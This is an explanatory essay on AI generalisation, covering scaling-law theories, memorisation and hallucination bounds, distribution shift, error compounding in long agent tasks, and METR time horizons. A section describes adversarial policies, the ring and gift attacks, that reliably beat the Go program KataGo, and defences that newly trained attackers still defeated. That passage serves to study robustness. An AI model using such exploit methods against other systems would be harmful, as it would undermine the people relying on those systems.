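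Michaud and colleagues first tested the mechanism on an artificial task that met their assumptions. Each input specified one of 500 subtasks and contained a string of 100 bits. The network had to report whether the sum of three of those bits was odd or even, and the subtask determined which three. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with α at 0.4. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

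They then studied real language models, the Pythia series, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters by their count. Loss fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for the first six models, but the seventh and largest did not fit. If the exponent holds and the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, halving the remaining loss would take a model about 4,200 times as large. The models' loss on most tokens was already close to zero. The average came mainly from the minority of tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits each, so a good model's average loss mostly reflects its worst predictions.

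Whether real models learn in separate skills is much less clear. On most tokens, performance improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such tokens draw on many skills, but concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also sorted 10,000 tokens into groups that seemed to rely on the same part of the smallest model. Their theory predicted that group size would fall with rank at a slope of −1.08, and they measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This result is compatible with the theory but hardly tests it, because the range allows values of α from about 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the remaining loss would take over 30 million times as many skills at the low end of that range and about five times as many at the high end.

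Researchers have since extended the model more than they have confirmed it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to cases where text is scarce. Repeating text adds no new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger language model depends on the amount of distinct text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts it to compare network designs that differ in the computations they can express. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work that supports the idea of hidden jumps. In that work, researchers split the loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had concealed.

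*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses measured properties of the language, such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, to predict how fast loss falls as data increases. This rival account does not need a list of skills, so a smooth power law is poor evidence that such a list exists.

Michaud and colleagues' model orders skills by frequency, not depth. It counts both retrieving a fact and carrying out an algorithm as skills, so the ten-thousandth skill could be following a plot twist or knowing the name of a village football ground. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model usually treats skills as independent, when many build on one another. This criticism would help Gwern's argument, because if later skills tend to combine earlier ones, rare skills should be deeper on average. But that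 applies only to the rare skills that do build on others.

The blogger Beren, in a follow-up to the essay *The Scaling Laws are in Our Stars*, explains why natural data might keep containing rarer and rarer things to learn. Categories divide into subcategories. If each category splits in two, each subcategory is half as common as its parent, but there are twice as many subcategories, so every level of detail contributes about as much as the last. He adds that a source can keep producing surprises without containing anything more to learn. For example, the flips of a biased coin stay unpredictable forever, although the only thing to learn is the bias.

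### Facts that understanding cannot supply

The strongest objection to the claim that the last errors need the most understanding is that many rare cases are isolated facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from understanding calendars. Gwern allowed for this in 2020. He thought that the rarest problems might have too few examples for a model to do better than memorise the answers, and that generalisation helps most on problems of intermediate rarity, which resemble others without being too similar. On that account, the errors that most need understanding come somewhat before the last ones.

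Feldman showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model may have to memorise such cases to be as accurate as possible. By his definition, a training procedure memorises an example's label if the resulting model gives that label but probably would not have done so if the example had been left out of the training data.

Suppose someone trains a model to name insects from a million photographs, and tens of thousands of species appear in only one photograph each. Each of those species adds little to the error rate, but together they could make up several per cent of the photographs the model is later used on. If nothing in the other photographs reveals a species' name, the model must memorise the label on its single photograph or get that species wrong. Some of the single photographs will be oddities of a kind that never recurs, but the training procedure has no way to distinguish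 these from the rest, so it has to memorise their labels too. Feldman proved that when data have a long enough tail, any procedure with close to the best possible error rate must memorise the labels of such single examples.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, were the first to test the theory on language tasks. They used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were missing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that their results and earlier ones on images support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the results extend to more typical data. Even so, the theorem gives us less reason to infer that a model generalises from its success on rare cases. If those cases have nothing useful in common with the others, a model that gets them right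 has probably memorised them.

Other facts never appear in the training data, so a model cannot memorise them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's error rate on arbitrary facts, those that follow no pattern, will be at least the singleton rate, apart from some correction terms. The singleton rate is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. If a training text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once, the singleton rate is 20%, so the model will get at least about one in five birthdays wrong.

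The reason goes back to an idea of Alan Turing's. If the million statements are shuffled, the last one is about someone new only if that person appears just once in the whole collection. Each statement is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is 20%, the share of statements about people who appear only once. The next question about a birthday, if it comes from the same source, therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone who isn't in the collection. If the model answers, it can only guess, and a guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365.

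The bound assumes that the model does not decline to answer, and the proof allows for departures from calibration. *Innovation* (2026) restates an earlier version, in which a perfectly calibrated model must produce falsehoods at roughly the rate at which unseen facts come up. That version, from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), distinguishes arbitrary facts from those whose truth can be determined systematically. The sum 2,555 + 1,445 may appear nowhere in a model's training data, but the rule for carrying still gives the answer. The bound therefore covers errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, but not the fragment adder's wrong sum.

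A model that does not know a birthday can say so instead of confidently giving a wrong one. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that such guesses persist partly because many tests score only accuracy, so a guess sometimes earns a point and admitting ignorance never does. In a talk, Vempala (2025) proposed giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. Inventing birthdays would then lower a model's score.

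### Which failures count as evidence

A remaining error is evidence about a model's understanding when the right answer follows from the text in front of it or from things it has had ample opportunity to learn. The errors involving the freezer, the character who comes back to life and the long carry all meet this condition. Errors about a stranger's birthday or an insect missing from the training photographs do not, and neither does the surprise that remains because the text could have continued in more than one way.

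Gwern's pronoun example can be either kind of error, though the loss in bits is the same. Janelle is usually a woman's name by convention, and a model trained without any examples of the name has no sure way to infer that. If the passage has already called Janelle "she", the next pronoun follows from the text, and a model that writes "he" has failed to track who the pronoun refers to.

One way to tell whether a model lacks a fact or can't use it reliably is to put the fact in the question. If the model chooses the right pronoun once the question states that Janelle is a woman, it only lacked that fact. If it still chooses the wrong one, it cannot reliably use the fact. The same check works on correct answers. A model that gives someone's birthday correctly may have memorised it, so an examiner learns more by inventing a person, stating their date of birth and asking how old they were on some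 other date.

Many real questions require both knowing facts and connecting them. A doctor who misses a rare disease may never have read about it, or may have read about it and failed to connect it with the patient's symptoms. The diagnosis is missed either way, but a textbook would help only in the first case.

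## How can two models with the same test score behave differently on unfamiliar cases?

Suppose two models each get 1% of a test wrong. Model A gets 1% of every kind of case wrong. Model B gets everything wrong in one region of the domain, which makes up 1% of the test, and everything else right. If that region makes up half of the cases in actual use, A's error rate is still 1%, but B's is 50%. The carrying adder resembles A, and the fragment adder resembles B. A's errors can still add up over a long task, but a change in the mix of cases does not raise its error rate.

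### How far can a shift raise the error rate?

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in the test, q(x) its probability in use, and e(x) the model's chance of getting it wrong. Let w be the largest value of q(x)/p(x) for any case. Then

error in use = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) e(x)

≤ w Σ p(x) e(x) = w × test error.

So the error rate in use is at most the test error times the largest ratio by which any case has become more common. In the example, cases in the bad region become 50 times as common, so the limit is 50 × 1% = 50%. B reaches this limit because its errors fall on those cases. A has the same limit, but its error rate stays at 1% because its errors are not concentrated there. We cannot tell from the test score alone where a model's errors fall.

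The bound is useless once the product reaches 100%. In the shop, each possible sum is about 10,000 times as common as it is among random sums, so the bound for either adder is 9,000%. Grouping the cases can help. Sums the fragment adder gets wrong make up 0.9% of random sums and 99% of the shop's. Treating them as one group gives a ratio of 110 and lowers the bound to 99%, which is that adder's true error rate in the shop. But grouping is safe only if the model's error rate within each group is the same in the test as in use, and we would need to know something about the model to be sure of that.

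Some cases, such as record-breaking weather, may never occur in the test, so the ratio of their frequency in use to their frequency in the test is infinite. If such cases make up a share s of those met in use, the best general upper limit on the error rate in use is s + w × test error, where w is the largest ratio among the cases the test did include. If 5% of cases are entirely new, even a perfect test score can't guarantee an error rate below 5%.

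*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an older kind of bound, which limits the change in accuracy to the distance between the two distributions. One such distance is the share of cases that would have to change from one kind to another to turn one distribution into the other. In the example this share is 49%, so the limit on the error in use is again 50%. The ratio bound is more useful for very accurate models. With a test error of 0.01%, it limits the error in use to 0.5%, while the older bound still allows 49%.

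### Copies that differ only by chance

Training can produce models that differ in this way without anyone intending it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained a hundred copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of a small final layer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on an average of 93% of the answers.

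McCoy and his co-authors then tested the copies on HANS, which targets shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. A model using it would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would have scored 50%. Where the shortcut gave the right answer, the copies averaged 96%.

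Even the best score, 66%, was only modestly better than guessing. No copy was right on more than 4% of the passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers". The copies differed in how much they relied on the shortcut, but none had learned the general rule for who did what to whom.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that small accidents determine which one a copy reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that copies that did relatively well on the shared-word problems and copies that failed badly lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Roughly, this means that gradually changing one kind of copy into the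 other produces worse models along the way.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where using a shortcut improves the score on such data. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a model that uses the marks will score better on such photographs than one that ignores them. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that has learned the right structure scores as well as the others, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

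One of the paper's examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 a day. This fits β = 0.3 and D = 10 days exactly, but it also fits β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. In the standard model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. More data from the early weeks would not help much, because both forecasts fit those weeks almost equally well.

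D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers with a standard design, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. They tested the models on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), corrupted versions of those photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

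| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies' scores vary much more on some corrupted images than on ordinary ones, and their scores on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do best on the corrupted ones. But most of the drop in score is common to all the copies. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, while the copies typically differ from their average by two or three.

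Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease had similar test scores, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a genetic score for predicting pressure inside the eye, all about equally accurate for British people. A version's accuracy on the British test data was only weakly related to its accuracy for other groups, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

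Models newer than BERT do somewhat better on HANS. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families on the same kind of sentence task, using at most 128 examples. The largest, OLMo2 32B, scored 98% on its ordinary test but only 67% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. Every model did poorly on at least one shifted test. After allowing for ordinary accuracy, they found that doing better on one shifted test did not reliably go with doing better on another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The models would probably score higher with more training examples, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a single shifted test.

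### Evidence that the ordinary score is a good guide

For many image classifiers, accuracy on ordinary test images is a very good guide to accuracy on shifted data, even though models with equal scores can differ in these ways. Miller and colleagues compared the two accuracies for more than 3,000 models, from simple methods such as copying the label of the most similar training image to large neural networks. The shifted data included newly collected photographs, satellite images from later years and pictures from wildlife cameras in new places.

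On most of these shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line. Ordinary accuracy accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy between models on a new version of the ImageNet test, and for 98% on the satellite images. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs, at 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for those trained from scratch. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted images, but by a predictable amount. Training a model for longer, using more data of the same kind or changing its size moved it along the line.

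The line is straight only on a scale that stretches out the two ends, where going from 98% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 60%. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Imagine that the examples of two classes form two clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions. A shift moves the clouds closer together, changes their width and pushes them in a random direction. If z is a classifier's accuracy on the stretched scale, its accuracy after the shift is approximately

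z′ = (α/γ) z,

where α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, and γ is the factor by which their width changes. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier that is 99% accurate falls to about 95%, and one that is 95% accurate falls to about 87%. The random push hardly matters, because in so many dimensions it is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on.

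Models A and B could not both be on such a line, because they have the same ordinary accuracy but very different accuracy after the shift. The line therefore suggests that the image classifiers mostly had the same weak regions, and that these shrank as ordinary accuracy rose. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) supports the idea that the weak regions were mostly the same. It found that a major reason for lower accuracy on shifted image sets was that they contained more of the kinds of image that already confused models.

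Miller and colleagues found a linear trend across models that ranged from poor to excellent, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were equally good, so the trend is compatible with the results on underspecification. A model with a higher test score will usually do better on shifted images too, but that does not help anyone choose between two models with the same score.

### Where the line breaks

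Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer at a hospital absent from their training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy also stopped following the line when they added random noise to ordinary photographs. It mostly followed the line again when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs, a condition their theory requires.

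A model's training data can also affect how it handles unfamiliar cases. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) compared 75 models and found that the relationship between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted images followed two separate lines, one for models trained on images alone and one for models trained on images with text. A model trained with text could score lower on ordinary images than one trained without it and still score higher on shifted images.

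Sometimes models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower accuracy on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. They point out that researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary scores will never see it. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that it can arise when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. Presumably a model can then use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, and so makes errors when those features change.

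The linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data may also come partly from averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted datasets for groups of examples on which models with better ordinary scores did worse. Across 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on all the shifted X-rays, but −0.60 on a group containing about three-quarters of them. The equivalent groups made up about half of a dataset of online comments, but only 6% of a set of drawings and paintings.

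A search like this could find a negative correlation by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each group on models they had not used in the search. Random groups of the same size still had strong positive correlations, and the most often misclassified examples had weak ones, so the groups are not just collections of hard cases. We know less about what the X-rays in the large group have in common. One category of lung-lining problem was only slightly more frequent there, at 68% compared with 61% overall. We also do not know how often patients like these would dominate at a real hospital.

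*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks show a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data because they leave out the shifts that would make a shortcut harmful. If so, the relationship is good evidence about how models handle mild shifts, such as a new batch of photographs, but poor evidence about how they handle shifts that remove whatever their shortcuts depend on.

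### Does scale close the gap?

Larger models usually make fewer errors on shifted data, but often because they make fewer errors everywhere. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger image classifiers performed better when images were gradually changed, for example to look more like paintings, and attributed part of this to their higher ordinary accuracy. In text search, *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that performance on shifted data improved steadily with model size, but more slowly than ordinary performance did.

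There is also a theoretical argument for larger models. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples given in the prompt. For a simplified kind of model, it proved that the largest shift the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so tolerating a shift twice as large takes four times the capacity. Tests on 21 real language models showed broadly the same trend, with diminishing returns for very deep ones.

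Other results show little or no benefit from larger models. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that making ordinary image classifiers larger had no effect on Camelyon17, and that only the first increase in size helped on satellite images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), larger versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, changed their answers more often when text was laid over the images. The smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, changed 25% of its answers, the 8-billion version 38%, and the 32-billion version 39%. Some of these changes may have been corrections, which weakens the evidence. On another test, larger models changed more often both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

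Changing the data or the training method has helped in cases where using a larger model did not. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, so a model can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* found that making ordinary classifiers larger did not help on this set. Classifiers that learn what each class looks like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart, did better when the test data differed from the training data, and their size did not explain the improvement.

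Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, improved an ordinary classifier by finding the exceptions in its training data and giving them more weight. A trained model handles the typical photographs with one shared rule but fits the exceptions one by one, so a small, fixed change to the image reverses its answer much more often on the exceptions. The added weight raised accuracy on the worst group from 57% to 81%. If the exceptions had been marked in advance, accuracy would have risen to 86%.

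Very broad training data has also brought large gains. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* credits models trained on data from across the web with dramatic improvements on unseen kinds of images. This fits the ratio bound, because a case that was absent from a narrow dataset may be common in a broad one, so using the model on it is no longer much of a shift. How far this applies to the leading models of 2026 is less clear, because the largest models tested by Boglioni and colleagues and in the Qwen3-VL comparison have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest current systems.

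### When something looks for the failures

In Miller and colleagues' theory, the line depends on the shift being independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift, the line can disappear. The ratio bound no longer helps either, because an adversary can make a rare case as common as they like.

An adversary who finds the region where B fails can make B fail every time. If A's errors are sporadic, like the carrying adder's, no input reliably makes A fail, and its failure rate stays at 1%. If A instead fails on fixed cases scattered across the domain, the adversary needs to find only one and repeat it.

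Failures can also become more common without an adversary. Suppose a dealer uses a model to value 10,000 cars and buys those priced well below the model's valuation. Fifty are real bargains, and the model values them correctly. It also greatly overvalues 100 ordinary cars, an error rate of 1%. The dealer buys all 150, so two-thirds of the purchases are mistakes. This would happen with either A or B, because the dealer chooses cars based on the model's valuations.

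The best-studied adversary comes from the board game Go, where players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see what move it would make, but could not see the network's internal numbers. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

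The first attacker got KataGo to end the game early, while KataGo was behind on points under the rules in use. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. The next attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

KataGo examines possible continuations before it moves, and its developers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers. At 4,096 visits per move, it plays far better than the best humans, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the ring attack. More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

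The attacker played Go so poorly that it lost to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a win almost impossible. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy. Other players have since used it to beat several other strong programs. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, so ordinary games evidently almost never reached it.

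KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- KataGo's own practice on ring positions, which continued and expanded.
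- Nine rounds in which an attacker looked for new weaknesses and KataGo trained against it.
- A new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different network design, in case KataGo's design was to blame.

Newly trained attackers beat all three.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
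| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more. The defences also had some effect. The ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won 4% at 4,096 visits.

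The May 2024 version of KataGo is the newest that Tseng and colleagues tested, so later versions may be stronger. They found that training KataGo against any one known attack took little computing power but did not help much against variations that a human would find no harder. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is the computing power needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defender.

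## What does a small error rate do over a long task, and when can errors be caught?

Suppose a job consists of 100 random four-digit sums and is useless unless every sum is right. Each adder gets 99.1% of sums right, so its chance of completing the job without an error is 0.991^100, or about 40%. A small error rate per sum can therefore produce a high failure rate over a long task, even without any distribution shift.

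### The compounding argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, turned this into an argument against language models, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes its answer one token at a time, basing each token on those before it. LeCun let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, according to the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

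P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. With a 0.1% error rate, it has a 90% chance. The number of steps it can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in the error rate raises that number from 69 to 693.

LeCun accepted that training reduces e, but he said in online posts (reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*) that the problem would remain as long as models write token by token. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) calls this the snowballing errors criticism. Brown University (2026) reported from a talk that LeCun still considers language models essentially a dead end.

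By the same formula, an improvement too small to notice on any one step can turn a long task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects compares a language model to a chip factory with 1,000 steps in a row. If each step is 99.9% reliable, 37% of the chips work, and if each is 99.99% reliable, 90% do.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent, and errors are never corrected.

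### How long a task can AI agents finish?

The research organisation METR tests AI agents, here meaning language models that use tools and work through a task in many steps. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, not how long the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

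In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord thought close enough to a third given the noise.

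The table gives later figures, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Newer models have since overtaken all three, but METR warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that few of its tasks are hard enough for the latest models.

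In the table, the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a tenth of the 50% horizon, not a third. Hamilton (2026) had already questioned the constant rate by fitting METR's earlier data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of completing a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ).

If κ is 1, this is Ord's model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. This convinced Ord, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he withdrew the constant half-life.

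The difference matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about ten minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of less than 40 seconds if κ were 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain".

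Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that Hamilton's result does not establish that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If the failure rate were also the same across tasks, the agent would complete 7% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 29%, and nearly all of those are of the easier type.

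METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent's chance of success varies greatly between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have the same result only 3% of the time. So many of the failures at an agent's 50% horizon are systematic, and another attempt would not help.

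### Does a step stay equally hard in a longer task?

Zhao also tested whether a model does as well on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Each task was a chain of calculations in which the model multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. The 48-step version began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With another small model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by about 32 percentage points when the chain grew from 48 steps to 96.

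The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly the level of the short version. The error rate per step therefore depends on the length of the whole task, which neither LeCun's formula nor a constant half-life allows for.

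*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's own mistakes can also raise its error rate. The researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be almost 5% per turn to produce that result.

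To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. The larger the share, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on that turn after an error-free record but still got worse when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Errors in these models are therefore not independent, and long tasks are harder than the formula implies.

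Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could manage no more than six without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 with it, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If one slip spoils the total, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. None of these models is newer than 2025.

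Another objection to a uniform error rate is that most tokens are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, and replaces the formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k is the number of key tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the rest have an error rate of 0.001%. The text is entirely correct 81% of the time. But a uniform error rate with the same average also gives 81%, so concentration alone changes nothing. It helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If the text doubles in length and has no more key tokens, the chance of success is still 80%. If the key tokens double as well, it falls to 66%.

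### Can a model recover from a mistake?

The assumption that errors are permanent is the easiest to attack. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can notice and correct a wrong answer, so its chance of being right can go up as well as down. Another replied that the longer a model writes, the further its text drifts from its training data, which may contain few examples of how to recover. On that view, models should recover well from mistakes that people often correct in public, such as bad grammar, and less well from mistakes in work such as scientific papers, where readers see only the finished version.

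Miranda suggests treating a model as either on track or off track. If it leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, it is on track about r/(r + e) of the time in a long task. With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is 95%, however long the task. Miranda proposes comparing this formula with (1 − e)ⁿ, the chance of making no errors in n steps, on real systems but gives no results yet. The formula suits tasks where only the final state matters, such as writing a program that has to work in the end, but not a payment run in which every transfer must be right the first time.

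### Voting on a million steps

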